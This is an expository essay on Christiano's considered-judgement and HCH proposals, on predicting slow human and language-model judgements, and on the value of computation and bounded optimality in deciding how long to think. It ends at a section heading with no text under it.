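In chess, the oracle J can spare a weak player from searching the whole game. Suppose someone who knows the rules but plays badly has to say whether White, who is about to move, can force a win. They list White's legal moves, perhaps 30, and ask J whether White can win from each resulting position. If J answers yes for at least one, they answer yes. When it is Black's turn, they answer yes only if J answers that White can win after every reply. Their answer is right as long as J is right about the next positions. If J = R[J], J's answers about those positions come from the same method applied one move later, and so on until checkmate, which anyone who knows the rules can recognize. By induction, all the answers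 are right. Without J, the person would have to examine about 10¹¹⁸ lines of play, assuming 80 turns with 30 moves available at each.

The induction works only if every question leads to simpler ones. Chess positions can recur, so a careless person might ask a question about position A whose answer depends on position B, which in turn depends on A. The person can avoid this loop by adding a limit to the question, such as "within the next 80turns", and lowering it by one with each further question.

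The same method works for long calculations. If the working state of the full bridge analysis fits in a gigabyte, the person can advance it by one step and ask J for the result of the rest. The person's considered judgement therefore includes the verdict of the thousand-hour analysis, although the definition doesn't make that verdict easy to obtain.

### Why a stable answer always exists

Some people have no considered judgement if J must always give the same answer to the same question. Suppose a contrary person answers one yes-or-no question with the opposite of J's answer. Then R[J] never matches J on that question. But J can also answer at random. If J answers yes with probability p, the person answers yes with probability 1 − p, and these probabilities are equal when p is one half.

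A random J of this kind always exists. For a single yes-or-no question, the person's probability of answering yes can be graphed against J's, and the graph fits in a square because both probabilities lie between 0 and 1. The person has time to consult J only a limited number of times, so a tiny change in J's probabilities makes only a tiny change in the person's, and the curve has no jumps. A curve without jumps that runs from the left side of the square to the right must meet the diagonal, where the two probabilities are equal. Brouwer's fixed point theorem extends this to any finite list of probabilities. Christiano caps each question and answer at a gigabyte, which makes the list finite, though extremely long.

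The theorem guarantees at least one solution, but there may be many. For example, if a person always repeats J's answer, every value of p is a solution.

### Training the predictor

Nobody can calculate J for every possible file, so Christiano approximates it with a powerful prediction algorithm, Predict. It reads a log L of earlier questions and answers and predicts the next entry. He defines J(Q) as Predict(L + Q), the predictor's guess at what would follow if someone added Q to the log. When someone asks the machine a question, it normally answers with a single call to Predict. One time in a hundred, it also does the following:

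1. It answers the question it received, again with a single call to Predict.
2. It draws a new question, Q, at random.
3. The person deliberates about Q for a few days, consulting J, and reaches the answer R[Q J].
4. The machine adds Q and R[Q J] to the log.

In step 3, the person never has to wait for someone else to deliberate, because each consultation is another call to Predict. In the log, R[Q J] always follows the question Q. So if Predict is always right, J(Q) equals R[Q J] for every question, and J meets the definition.

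Christiano points out that this version fails if Predict makes even a few mistakes. Almost every random file is meaningless, so a predictor could be right about 99.999 percent of random questions and wrong about every question anyone would want to ask. The log would hardly ever contain evidence of these errors. The person's behaviour is also hard to predict in the rare cases that matter. Someone who tossed 100,000 coins and found that they spelled out a sensible question about scientific method would reasonably suspect a trick and might not answer normally.

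The fix is to have Predict generate the practice questions too. The machine puts a 0 in the log before a question with its answer, and a 1 before a question on its own. To choose Q, it writes a 1 and uses Predict to generate the question that follows. After the person has deliberated about Q, the machine picks at random one of the questions J has just answered, which are Q and any the person asked while deliberating. It then tosses a coin to decide whether to log Q with the person's answer or the picked question on its own.

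If the predictions are good, the practice questions have the same mixture of subjects as the questions J has to answer. Suppose a council asks the machine whether bridges are safe. An engineer deliberating about one bridge will ask J about girders, joints and soil. Those questions enter the log, so Predict learns to propose similar ones, and later engineers spend their days on joints as well as on whole bridges. The practice on joints matters because the verdict on a bridge can be no better than the answers about joints it relies on.

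Rare questions still get few logged answers. Suppose one question in 10,000 concerns a type of suspension cable. Only 1 percent of questions trigger a deliberation, and half of those deliberations add an answer to the log, so the machine would answer about two million questions for each logged answer about such cables. A follow-up post, *active learning for opaque predictors*, looks for a way to choose the questions that most need human feedback using the predictors' own output. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* applies the basic idea to machines that trade assets or operate heavy equipment. The machine would very occasionally consult a person before acting, and otherwise do what it predicts the person would have told it to do.

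### What the procedure costs

Suppose a deliberation takes 16 hours, or two working days. One question in a hundred triggers a deliberation, so the expected human time per question is 0.01 × 16 = 0.16 hours, just under ten minutes. How often the person consults J while deliberating doesn't change this figure, because those consultations never trigger further deliberations.

Ten minutes of deliberation per question is manageable for a council that asks ten questions a week. But a machine that answered a thousand questions a day would need more than 160 hours of deliberation daily, or about 20 people working full time. It would have to consult people on much less than 1 percent of its questions, and would therefore learn more slowly.

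Christiano introduces the scheme by saying that the machine asks for help with 1 percent of the questions it answers, which could also describe a more expensive design. In this variant, each question the person asks J while deliberating has its own 1 percent chance of triggering another full deliberation. Write T for the expected human time per question and k for the number of times the person consults J. Then

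T = 0.01 × (16 + kT), so T = 0.16 / (1 − 0.01k).

| Consultations per deliberation (k) | Expected human time per question |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 hours |
| 30 | 0.23 hours |
| 50 | 0.32 hours |
| 90 | 1.6 hours |
| 99 | 16 hours |
| 100 or more | no finite limit |

At k = 100, each deliberation triggers one more on average, so the expected total is infinite. A person checking 30 chess moves would be well below 100, but someone who carefully cross-checked everything could easily reach it. The listed steps avoid this problem because the people who deliberate rely on predictions alone.

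### Whether the answers would be good

Considered judgement is limited by how well the person uses the oracle. Christiano gives the example of a four-year-old, whose considered judgement about political economy would probably be no better than their first reaction. An adult who had seconds to deliberate instead of days would also do badly. A much wiser being might conclude from our considered judgement that the process was fine but we weren't smart enough to use it.

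He replies that there may be a threshold that the child falls below but that adults with a few days are above. He calls being above this threshold universality. Adults know to ask questions like "How should I approach this question?", and they have time to use the answers. In chess, a four-year-old with the oracle would still play terribly, while an adult would probably play perfectly. Even if no such threshold exists, he thinks our considered judgement would be much wiser than we are now.

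Chess is a favourable case for this reply, because a simple procedure solves it and each step is easy to check. Political economy has no known procedure like that, so we can't infer much from chess about where the threshold is for messier subjects, or whether they have one. Christiano returns to the question in *Towards formalizing universality*, asking whether large enough teams of people can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some reasoning works but is fundamentally beyond human understanding. He proposes a formal property, ascription universality, meant to capture the idea that a question-answering system is better informed than any particular simpler computation.

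A second objection is that a bad answer could perpetuate itself. Christiano imagines a "virus" V, an answer that makes anyone who reads it give V as their own answer to any question they were considering. If J always returns V, then so does R[J], and the definition counts V as the person's considered judgement about everything. He thinks this case is unlikely, since people can answer some questions without consulting J. But he takes milder versions seriously, especially when questions depend on each other in a circle or when the person uses J to search through every possibility.

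A search shows why. Suppose an engineer finishes each search for a bridge design by asking J for the best design, and keeps whichever of the two they like more. On their own they find the best design only one time in a thousand. If J returns it with probability p, the engineer ends up with it with probability

p + 0.001 × (1 − p),

which equals p only when p = 1. In considered judgement, a one-in-a-thousand discovery becomes a certainty. Unfortunately, the calculation also works for a dangerous design that looks better to the engineer than any sound one. The process finds the most convincing answer, which may not be the best.

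Christiano replies that having an oracle lets people be extremely careful. They can ask whether a step might introduce an error, repeat a comparison in several ways, or ask whether there is any reason not to look at an answer. If no amount of care were enough, he would restrict them to questions that always lead to simpler ones, as in chess with a limit on the number of turns.

He compares the problem to computing with unreliable parts, which works only if the checks remove more errors than they add. In a position White can't win, all 30 of J's answers should be no, and one false yes is enough to mislead the person. If J is wrong 1 percent of the time and its errors are independent, the person will be wrong with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 percent. A predictor trained on such answers would get worse. But if the person asks each question in three different ways and takes the majority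 answer, the chance of error falls to about 0.9 percent, slightly below J's own, so errors shrink from one round to the next. A real predictor is likely to repeat its mistakes when a question is rephrased, so the three answers would not be fully independent and the improvement could disappear.

The last difficulty is that reflection doesn't reveal facts the person has no evidence about. Someone who doesn't know the mass of Mars won't find it by consulting their considered judgement. Christiano thinks this is probably not a drawback for a machine that uses considered judgement to decide what to do, because the right decision may be to do an experiment. If nobody has tested the soil under the bridge's piers, the engineer's considered judgement would presumably be to drill for samples.

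He also treats sufficiently complex calculations as facts of this kind, which limits how much work an agent can save by predicting its considered judgement. The definition includes the verdict the agent would reach after a thousand hours, but a predictor that can't work out that verdict will at best return a probability or advise running the full analysis.

### Humans consulting HCH

Christiano put the idea more simply in *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), a post first published in January 2016. A person called Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano called this process HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", and considered it the best available way to specify a person's enlightened judgement precisely. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated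 volition has a similar aim but doesn't specify the procedure in this way.

One reader, Richard_Kennaway, asked how the chain of copies could ever end. If Hugh just passes the question to the machine, his copy will do the same, and nobody will do any work. Another reader, Vaniver, replied that this strategy fails but others succeed. Hugh can answer any question that is easy enough and split the rest into smaller ones. To prove a conjecture, he might decide that it would follow from three lemmas and ask the machine about each. The copy who receives the first lemma might need three more, and the splitting continues until a copy gets a lemma he can prove directly.

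The reader cousin_it asked what HCH could achieve with limits, such as ten levels of people who each have one day and ten questions. The tree would contain about 1.1 billion people and use around three million years of human thought. Christiano guessed that a tree of people who knew no calculus could discover general relativity, provided they could also pass each other pointers to material, but he said most people were less optimistic. cousin_it replied that a day is too short to become fluent in calculus. Three million years of thought in one-day pieces may achieve much less than a single long career if some ideas only make sense to a person who has spent years on the subject. The main disagreement about HCH is whether most problems can be split into day-sized pieces.

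cousin_it also worried about answers that brainwash the reader. Christiano agreed that HCH has more than one solution unless questions always lead to simpler ones. He said that if one of the solutions is bad, someone has to do the work of ruling it out, and he wouldn't count on a training method to find the good one.

Nobody can build HCH itself, so the post defines versions that people could build. For a prediction algorithm P, HCHᴾ is P's prediction of what a person would say after consulting HCHᴾ. The 1 percent procedure produces something like HCHᴾ. A direct prediction of HCH's conclusions would generally be better, but nobody can train P to make one because nobody can run HCH to get examples. A second version replaces prediction with reinforcement learning, which searches for answers the person will rate highly. A third uses prediction market prices.

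None of these versions can be more capable than the predictor, learner or market inside it. Christiano doesn't know whether they would even be as capable, but he suspects that the reinforcement learning version would be and the other two would not. A bounded agent can therefore use training on considered answers to direct a predictor's abilities towards the right target, but not to increase them.

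### Predicting slow judgements from quick ones

The research organization Ought and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute jointly made the first sizeable attempt to predict people's slow judgements. A slow judgement might take hours of human work, so collecting thousands is expensive. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) tried to avoid this expense by combining a few slow judgements with many quick ones. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* describes the work as a step towards distillation, in which a fast system learns to imitate judgements that took people a long time or a lot of help.

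More than 800 people gave over 25,000 judgements on two tasks. In the first, they estimated, without looking anything up, which of two quantities was larger, for example whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. They entered a probability within 15 seconds and could revise it during the next 60 seconds and again during a further 180. In the second, they had a search engine and judged whether a politician's statement was true, in stages of 30, 90 and 360 seconds.

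The researchers then trained several algorithms to predict slow judgements they had held back. To simulate a cheap dataset, they also hid all but about 3 percent of the slow judgements in the training data. The results are mean squared errors, so lower is better:

| Method | Politics, all slow judgements | Politics, few slow judgements | Estimation, all slow judgements | Estimation, few slow judgements |
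|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.138 | 0.138 |
| Regression on all users' judgements of the question | 0.123 | 0.127 | 0.098 | 0.114 |
| Matrix method used in film recommendations | 0.124 | 0.127 | 0.102 | 0.112 |
| Neural network | 0.130 | 0.129 | 0.136 | 0.138 |
| Predict the true answer with full confidence | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.216 | 0.216 |

The best method had 29 percent less error than constant guessing on the estimation task, but only 10 percent less on the political one. It relied on other people's judgements of the same question, and ignored the question's wording and who was answering. It therefore couldn't have made predictions for a question that nobody had answered yet, which is when a forecast would be most useful.

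The bottom row comes from a method that was told the correct answers. It did much worse than guessing 50 percent every time, because people often remained unsure or wrong even after deliberating. Predicting what someone will conclude requires knowing the person's limits as well as the subject.

Evans and colleagues judged their dataset a poor test. The slow judgements were more accurate than the quick ones, but by less than they had hoped. Differences between users were hard to distinguish from noise, and fewer than 2,500 questions per task were too few for the algorithms to learn what makes a question difficult. For most of the judgements the algorithms had to predict, the researchers had also removed the same person's quick judgement of that question, so the errors are weak evidence of how well someone's first reaction predicts their later view. "Slow" meant at most eight minutes, compared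 with the days in Christiano's definition. The researchers recommended tasks on which further work makes more difference. Ought has since discontinued its data-collection app.

### Language models that forecast their own reasoning

Language models have made slow judgements much easier to collect. Many can either answer directly or first write out a long chain of reasoning, so researchers can compare a model's forecast of its reasoned answer with the actual one as often as they like.

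*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav et al., 2026) ran this comparison on two-option ethical dilemmas. The researchers generated 750 and kept the 196 on which three other language models disagreed most. For each dilemma, each model gave its probability of choosing each option, both directly and after step-by-step reasoning. It also predicted, without reasoning, what it would say after reasoning. The researchers averaged ten reasoned answers to get the target, then measured how far the direct answer and the prediction were from it.

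Their measure was the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) · log(p(x) / q(x)),

which is 0 when q matches p and grows as they move apart. Suppose a model gives option A 80 percent after reasoning. If its direct answer was 50 percent, the divergence is 0.19. If its forecast was 70 percent, the divergence is only 0.03.

GPT-5.2's forecasts were, on average, much closer to its reasoned answers than its direct answers were. An agent needs this comparison because it tests whether a forecast of its smarter self is better than its present opinion. Naphade and colleagues conclude that the model has access to its long-term behaviour without carrying it out.

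Another explanation is that asking the model about its future self made it think more carefully about the dilemma, rather than predict its own answer. The researchers' analysis of a different model, Qwen3-32B, fits this. When asked for a forecast, that model spread its attention more widely over the text of the dilemma, and the researchers suggest that this produces a broader analysis like the one in a chain of reasoning. The difference matters when long reasoning leads to a mistake, since a real forecast would include the mistake and a more careful answer might avoid it. Otherwise, an agent may not care which explanation is right, as long as the answer is closer to its reasoned one. Comparing the forecasts with answers to a prompt that only asked for care would help to tell the two explanations apart. The result also comes from a single preprint and one type of question.

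Naphade and colleagues also found that models, on average, predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. Similarity could explain this without any special self-knowledge. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Song and colleagues, who found that models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and that a model's advantage in predicting itself was no larger than expected from similarity alone. Similarity may be enough for estimating a smarter self, but it should help less as the improvement gets bigger.

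Other researchers have tried to predict a model's eventual answer from its internal state instead of asking the model for it. For *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025), they recorded this state after the model had read a multiple-choice question but before it wrote any reasoning, then trained simple classifiers to predict which option it would finally choose, using eight sets of questions. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that a similar method can predict, after only the first few words or word fragments of reasoning, whether the final answer will be correct. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) separates predicting correctness from finding when the model's preference for its own eventual answer becomes stable, since a model can also settle early on a wrong answer. The bridge program would need a signal of stable preference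 to forecast the verdict of its longer run, and a signal of correctness to decide whether to trust that verdict.

Early signals of the final answer may be easy to find because later reasoning often changes little. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that when a model's first step was wrong, its final answer was usually wrong too. When the first step was enough for a correct answer, the model still wrote roughly as much afterwards as it did following a wrong one. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) measures how often a model changes its answer while reasoning and how much it writes after the last change, partly to estimate how much computation stopping early would save.

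Evans and colleagues had the same problem with their human volunteers. If longer thought changes the verdict on only one question in ten, a forecaster that always predicts no change is right 90 percent of the time without using any information about the longer process. A useful forecaster has to identify which verdicts will change. The direct answers in the study of ethical dilemmas are therefore a better baseline than chance.

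Asking a model about itself may also be the wrong method. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) argues that language models' self-descriptions are generic, meaning that they reveal little about the particular model. Its tests include an alternative in which an auxiliary model turns a general description of a situation into 25 concrete conversations, the model under test plays each one twice, and a grader counts how often it takes the action in question. The bridge program could do something similar by running the full analysis on a small sample of similar designs. This would give it real verdicts to generalize from, but each would take a thousand hours.

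## How much thinking an estimate is worth

Running the full analysis on even a few sample designs would occupy the bridge program's machine for months, so the program has to decide whether the results would be worth the time. An agent faces the same decision whenever it could forecast what a smarter version of itself would conclude. The forecast might be good enough to act on, or so weak that the agent should either run the full analysis or choose without further thought.

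The value of computation measures this. It is the expected gain in decision quality from a piece of thinking, minus its cost:

value of computation = expected value of the best choice after thinking − expected value of the best choice now − cost of thinking.

The formula is based on an idea from I. J. Good. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) explains that Good used "type I rationality" for reasoning that follows decision theory regardless of the resources it uses, and "type II rationality" for behaviour that takes those resources into account. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) credits James Matheson with noting in 1968 that decision theory could be used to choose computations. That same year, Good independently proposed using the idea to control a chess program's search.

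### A choice between two options

Suppose an agent must choose between A, which is worth 10, and B, which is equally likely to be worth 13 or 5. B is worth 9 on average, so without further thought the agent should take A. A full analysis would reveal B's value at a cost of 1. Half the time the agent would find that B is worth 13 and take it, and otherwise it would take A. Its choice would then be worth 0.5 × 13 + 0.5 × 10 = 11.5 on average, so the value of the analysis is

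11.5 − 10 − 1 = 0.5.

The agent could instead buy a forecast of what the analysis would reveal. Suppose the forecast costs 0.1 and is right 80 percent of the time, whichever value B has. After a favourable forecast, B is worth 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 5 = 11.4 on average, so the agent takes B. After an unfavourable one, B is worth only 6.6, so it takes A. The two forecasts are equally likely, and the value of buying one is

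0.5 × 11.4 + 0.5 × 10 − 10 − 0.1 = 0.6.

So the forecast is a slightly better buy than the analysis, even though it is wrong one time in five.

The agent can also buy the forecast first and then reconsider whether to buy the analysis. After a favourable forecast, the analysis would raise the expected value from 11.4 to 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 10 = 12.4, a gain that exactly equals its cost of 1. After an unfavourable forecast, it would raise the expected value from 10 to 10.6, a gain of only 0.6, so buying it would lose 0.4.

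These results depend on what the analysis costs. The table gives the net gain from each plan, compared with taking A immediately, when the forecast costs 0.1:

| Cost of full analysis | Full analysis only | Forecast only | Forecast, then analysis if favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1.5 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

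If the analysis costs less than 0.8, the agent should skip the forecast and run the analysis. If it costs between 0.8 and 1, the agent should buy the forecast and run the analysis only if the forecast is favorable. If it costs more than 1, the agent should act on the forecast alone. But when the analysis costs 1 and the forecast costs more than 0.2, the agent should skip the forecast and run the analysis.

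A forecast also has to be accurate enough to change the choice. If it were right only 60 percent of the time, B would be worth 9.8 after a favourable forecast, and the agent would still take A. The agent would learn something about B but gain nothing from it. In this example, the forecast has value only if it is right more than 62.5 percent of the time.

### Uncertainty about one's own finished reasoning

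Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman apply the same reasoning to an agent that is unsure what it would conclude if it finished thinking. In their example, a 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has difficulty breathing, and a computer has to recommend whether to put her on a mechanical ventilator. Delay could lead to cardiac arrest if she is in respiratory failure, but putting her on the ventilator unnecessarily may mean a long stay in hospital while doctors wean her off it.

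They write φ for the probability of respiratory failure that the computer would report if it had time to complete its calculation. Before then, the computer has only a probability distribution over φ. If it must act at once, it should use the average of that distribution, which agrees with the reflection principle. The value of learning φ immediately and for free is

Σ p(φ) · (value of the best decision given φ) − (value of the best decision given the average of φ).

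For example, suppose the bridge program estimates that φ, its thousand-hour credence that a bridge is safe, is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3, so its present credence is 0.6. Building is worth 1 if the bridge is safe and −1 if it isn't, and not building is worth 0. At its present credence, the program would build, with an expected value of 0.2. If it knew φ, it would build at 0.9, with an expected value of 0.8, and not build at 0.3, with a value of 0. These average 0.4, so learning φ is worth 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2.

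If the two possible credences were 0.7 and 0.6, the program would build either way, and learning φ would be worth nothing. An agent may therefore be quite unsure what its smarter self would conclude and still have no reason to find out. The formula also gives an upper limit on the value of a forecast of φ, because a forecast can't be worth more than learning φ itself.

Most calculations don't produce their whole answer at the end, so the agent also has to decide when to stop. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, consider a calculation whose result improves quickly at first and then more slowly. After t seconds, the result is worth 1 − e^(−kt), where k measures the speed of improvement, and each second of delay costs c. The agent should stop when the next moment of improvement is worth exactly what it costs, which happens at

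t = ln(k / c) / k.

With k = 0.1 and c = 0.04, the best stopping time is 9.16 seconds and the net value is 0.23. If the penalty for delay, c, doubles to 0.08, the best stopping time falls by about three quarters, to 2.23 seconds, and the net value falls to 0.02. The agent needs an estimate of k to use this formula, and it might get one from learned forecasts of its own performance.

### Valuing one computation at a time

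An agent usually has many small computations to choose from, and the result of one affects which it should do next. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's 1991 definition of the value of a computation. It is the expected improvement in the decision if the agent performs the computation and then continues thinking in the best possible way, minus a penalty for all that thinking. This is the right quantity, but calculating it can be harder than making the original decision, because the agent has to work out the best way to continue after every possible result.

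A common shortcut is to value each computation as if it were the last. The agent performs the best one if its expected benefit outweighs the time and compute it uses, and otherwise stops and acts. The shortcut fails when no single computation could change the choice but several together could.

In the two-option example, suppose the agent can buy independent forecasts that are each right 60 percent of the time and cost 0.02 each. One favourable forecast leaves B at 9.8, still below A, so the shortcut values a forecast at −0.02 and the agent takes A without buying any. But after two favourable forecasts, B has a 69 percent chance of being worth 13, which raises its expected value to about 10.5. The first two forecasts are both favourable 26 percent of the time, so the expected benefit is 0.14. If the agent buys a second forecast only after a favourable first one, it spends 0.03 on average.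 The plan therefore gains 0.11, even though buying only one forecast would lose 0.02.

Hay and colleagues model an agent for which each computation reduces its utility by c. When the agent stops, it receives the expected value of whichever option then looks best. They prove that in this model an agent using the shortcut may stop too early, but never continues when the best possible policy would stop.

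They also limit how long an ideal agent thinks. Write N for the number of computations it performs. Then

E[N] ≤ (expected value of choosing with perfect information − expected value of the best choice now) / c.

Perfect information is worth 1.5 in the two-option example, so if each computation subtracts 0.02 from the agent's utility, the ideal agent performs at most 75 on average, though it may perform many more on a particular occasion. In an example from Hay and colleagues, one option succeeds half the time and the other succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. Each simulated success of the uncertain option doubles the odds that its rate is two thirds, and each failure halves them. After equal numbers of successes and failures, the agent is back to its initial beliefs, so if the first simulation was worth running, the next one is too. The agent can therefore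 lose more utility by computing than the decision is worth, though the probability of such a long run falls exponentially with its length.

Adding an option can also change which question is most worth thinking about, even if the thinking reveals nothing about that option. In another example from the same paper, X is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, Y is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and checking either one subtracts 0.2 from what the agent ends up with. Suppose the agent can make only one check. Without any check it would take Y, which is worth 1 on average. Checking Y is pointless, because even at 0.25 it beats X's average of 0. Checking X gains 0.05 on average, after subtracting the 0.2. Now add a third option worth exactly 1. Checking Y now gains 0.175, because the agent can take the new option if Y turns out to be worth 0.25, while checking X still gains only 0.05.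 So an agent can't make a permanent ranking of questions by how much thought they deserve.

A less drastic shortcut, which Hay and colleagues call the blinkered policy, considers any number of further computations as long as they all concern the same option. They tested it on simulated choices among 25 options with unknown success rates. It clearly beat the other methods they tried when scored on both the loss from choosing a worse option and a penalty for each computation. The one-at-a-time shortcut stopped improving as the penalty shrank, because it quickly reached a point where no single computation could change its choice.

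Researchers tested a related rule in Go, on a small 9×9 board. Go programs often choose moves by simulating many games from the current position. The new rule picked the first move of each simulation by estimating how likely the result was to change the program's choice. It stopped when no simulation seemed valuable enough, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. With 10,000 simulations per move, the program using this rule won 64 percent of its games against a version using a standard method. Stopping early helped most with a medium number of simulations per move. With few, it led to poor moves, and with very many, the saved simulations did little to improve later moves.

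### Deciding how to decide

Deciding whether to think also takes thought. The statistician Leonard Savage saw this difficulty in 1967. He observed that decision theory requires someone who bets on a remote digit of pi to calculate it, even if the calculation costs more than the prize, and he asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, "or would that entail paradox?"

The paradox Savage feared is a regress. If finding the best action takes more thinking than an agent can do, the agent could look for the best way of choosing an action, but finding that may take just as much thinking. It could then look for the best way of choosing a way of choosing, and so on. Thorstad (2022) treats this regress as one of two paradoxes of bounded rationality and proposes a single solution to both.

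A designer can end the regress early with a rule that takes little computation. Horvitz and Breese consider an agent that can spend time planning a calculation before running it. Suppose the bridge program wants a result worth 90 percent of the full value, using a calculation that improves as before with k = 0.1 per hour. Without planning, it needs 23 hours. If each hour of planning raises k by 0.05, the program finishes soonest by planning for 4.8 hours and calculating for 6.8, about 11.6 hours in total. If each hour of planning raises k by less than about 0.004, the program should not plan at all.

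The program also has to spend time working out this split, but it can use a formula that takes the same short time for every problem. Horvitz and Breese add that constant to the total. This stops the regress, but the program then has to rely on the formula and the numbers in it. If planning helps less than those numbers indicate, the program will probably divide its time badly, and it can't detect the mistake from the formula.

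#### Lipman's fixed point

The economist Barton Lipman formalized the regress in *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991). He imagines a person who can take either $100 or a prize that depends on a 500-digit number. The prize is nothing if the number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The person can see the number and knows the rule, but doesn't know what the prize is. Lipman represents this by letting the person treat both answers as possible, although one is logically impossible. Thinking then consists of ruling out impossible states.

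Once we allow for this uncertainty, the person has more than two options. They can use a calculator, try an approximation or buy a book of algorithms. They may also be unsure how well each of these methods works, which gives them further options for finding out. Write U(O) for the person's uncertainty about a set of options O, and D(U) for the options they have for resolving some uncertainty U, including choosing an action straight away. The regress stops if there is a set of options that satisfies

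O = D(U(O)).

Such a set already contains every way of thinking about every option in it, so going up another level adds nothing.

Lipman proves that a set like this exists, although adding one level at a time may not reach it, even after infinitely many steps. For example, a procedure could do one computation from the first level, then one from the second, and so on without end, so it wouldn't belong to any single level. Lipman therefore keeps adding levels beyond the infinite sequence until nothing new appears. The infinite sequence alone is enough if each computation has finitely many possible results and uses only finitely many aspects of the person's uncertainty, and if every procedure eventually stops.

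The person chooses whatever looks best to them and doesn't have to think through all these levels. The levels let an economist describe everything the person might choose. Lipman concludes that it is consistent to assume that a person with limited reasoning picks the way of deciding that looks best to them.

This is less helpful to an agent that wants advice. The proof doesn't construct the set of options or show how the agent should form its opinion of each one, and that opinion may be badly wrong. Lipman also points out that no procedure in the set can resolve the uncertainty about itself, so an agent that follows the procedure that looks best can't use it to settle whether it was the right one.

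How the problem is presented to the agent also matters. In Lipman's example, someone choosing among 45,000 strategies will probably notice if the second on the list is always better than the first, but may not notice if the better strategy is number 20,000. Both lists contain the same information, so this is close to Schwarz's view that the difficulty is in accessing it.

#### The procedure that nobody checks

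A more informal argument concerns whether an agent can justify how it spends its time. Suppose the bridge program stops judging bridges for a day and finds a faster algorithm. It then needs a policy for how often to look for better algorithms, and then a way to improve that policy. Each new level takes time away from judging bridges, so the program has to stop at some level. Whichever level it stops at, it will not have compared the procedure there with any alternative.

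If someone asks the program why it spent the last hour as it did, it can cite its policy, and then the tests that favoured the policy. Eventually its explanation reaches the procedure it has not tested, even though that procedure directs everything else it does.

One reply is that some improvements save more time than they take to find, and that this is easy to check. If the new algorithm took a day to find and saves an hour per design, the program recovers the time after 24 designs, whatever led it to search. But the program learns this only after the search has succeeded, and it needed to know beforehand whether to search. Another reply is that the gains usually shrink as an agent goes up the levels, so it can safely stop after two or three. This seems right as a rule of thumb, but it is a generalization from experience that the agent hasn't tested in its own case.

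The informal argument is compatible with Lipman's theorem. Lipman shows that we can describe the agent's choice consistently, while the conclusion of the argument is that the agent can't vouch for that choice. His remark that no procedure resolves the uncertainty about itself supports this conclusion.

### Judging the whole program

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, avoid asking the agent to justify each step. They object that Good's type II rationality, as they interpret it, requires the best possible deliberation for every decision, when finding that deliberation may itself be extremely expensive. Their alternative is bounded optimality. An agent is bounded-optimal if it runs the best program that its machine can run:

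the program l that maximizes V(l, M, E).

Here M is the machine, E is the set of environments the agent might face, with their probabilities, and V is the expected utility of what happens when the program runs in those environments. What happens includes the delays caused by thinking, so V already accounts for their effect on utility.

Russell and Subramanian illustrate this with tournament chess on a computer with 8 megabytes of memory. That is about 67 million bits, so the memory can hold about 2^67,000,000 different programs, some of which play legal chess. A finite machine can run only a finite set of programs, and one program, or a small group of equivalent ones, has the best expected results (Russell 2017, *Defining Intelligence*). So the standard is always achievable, whereas no program can play perfect chess within the time limit.

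They also work out the best program in some simple cases. Suppose an agent has three procedures for making a decision. The first takes 2 seconds and gives a result worth 0.2, the second takes 5 seconds for 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds for 0.7. If the deadline is exactly 10 seconds away, the agent should run only the 7-second procedure. If there is no deadline but each second reduces the result's value by a fixed amount, it should run whichever procedure has the highest value after that reduction.

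The answer changes if the deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the next 10 seconds. The 7-second procedure finishes in time only 30 percent of the time, so running it alone is worth 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one is worth 0.25. The agent has the first result if the deadline comes between 2 and 7 seconds, and the second, better result if it comes later. The agent doesn't need to reconsider its plan as time passes, because the designer has already compared the sequences.

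Bounded optimality therefore moves the regress from the agent to its designer. The designer still has to decide how long to look for a good program and can't search all 2^67,000,000 of them. But the designer can do this work once, without a deadline, and every decision the program makes will benefit from it. Horvitz and Breese calculate the lifetime value of a planning ability by multiplying the average gain per problem by the number of problems. A month of design work that saves an hour per bridge would be worthwhile for ten thousand bridges but not for ten.

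A bounded-optimal program may also be unable to verify that it is the best program for its machine. A bounded-optimal bridge program might use a rule because it works well on bridges in general, even though it works badly on this one. If the town starts to build a new type of bridge, the program may no longer be the best for its machine.

Bounded optimality treats an agent's machine as fixed, but *Pushing the Bounds of Bounded Optimality and Rationality* (2023) proposes that thinking can change some of an agent's limits, which makes them part of what the agent is optimizing. If the bridge program could buy more memory, it would have to compare the best program for its present machine with the best program for the larger one. It would have to estimate the second without running it, which again means forecasting a smarter version of itself.

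### Systems that decide how long to think

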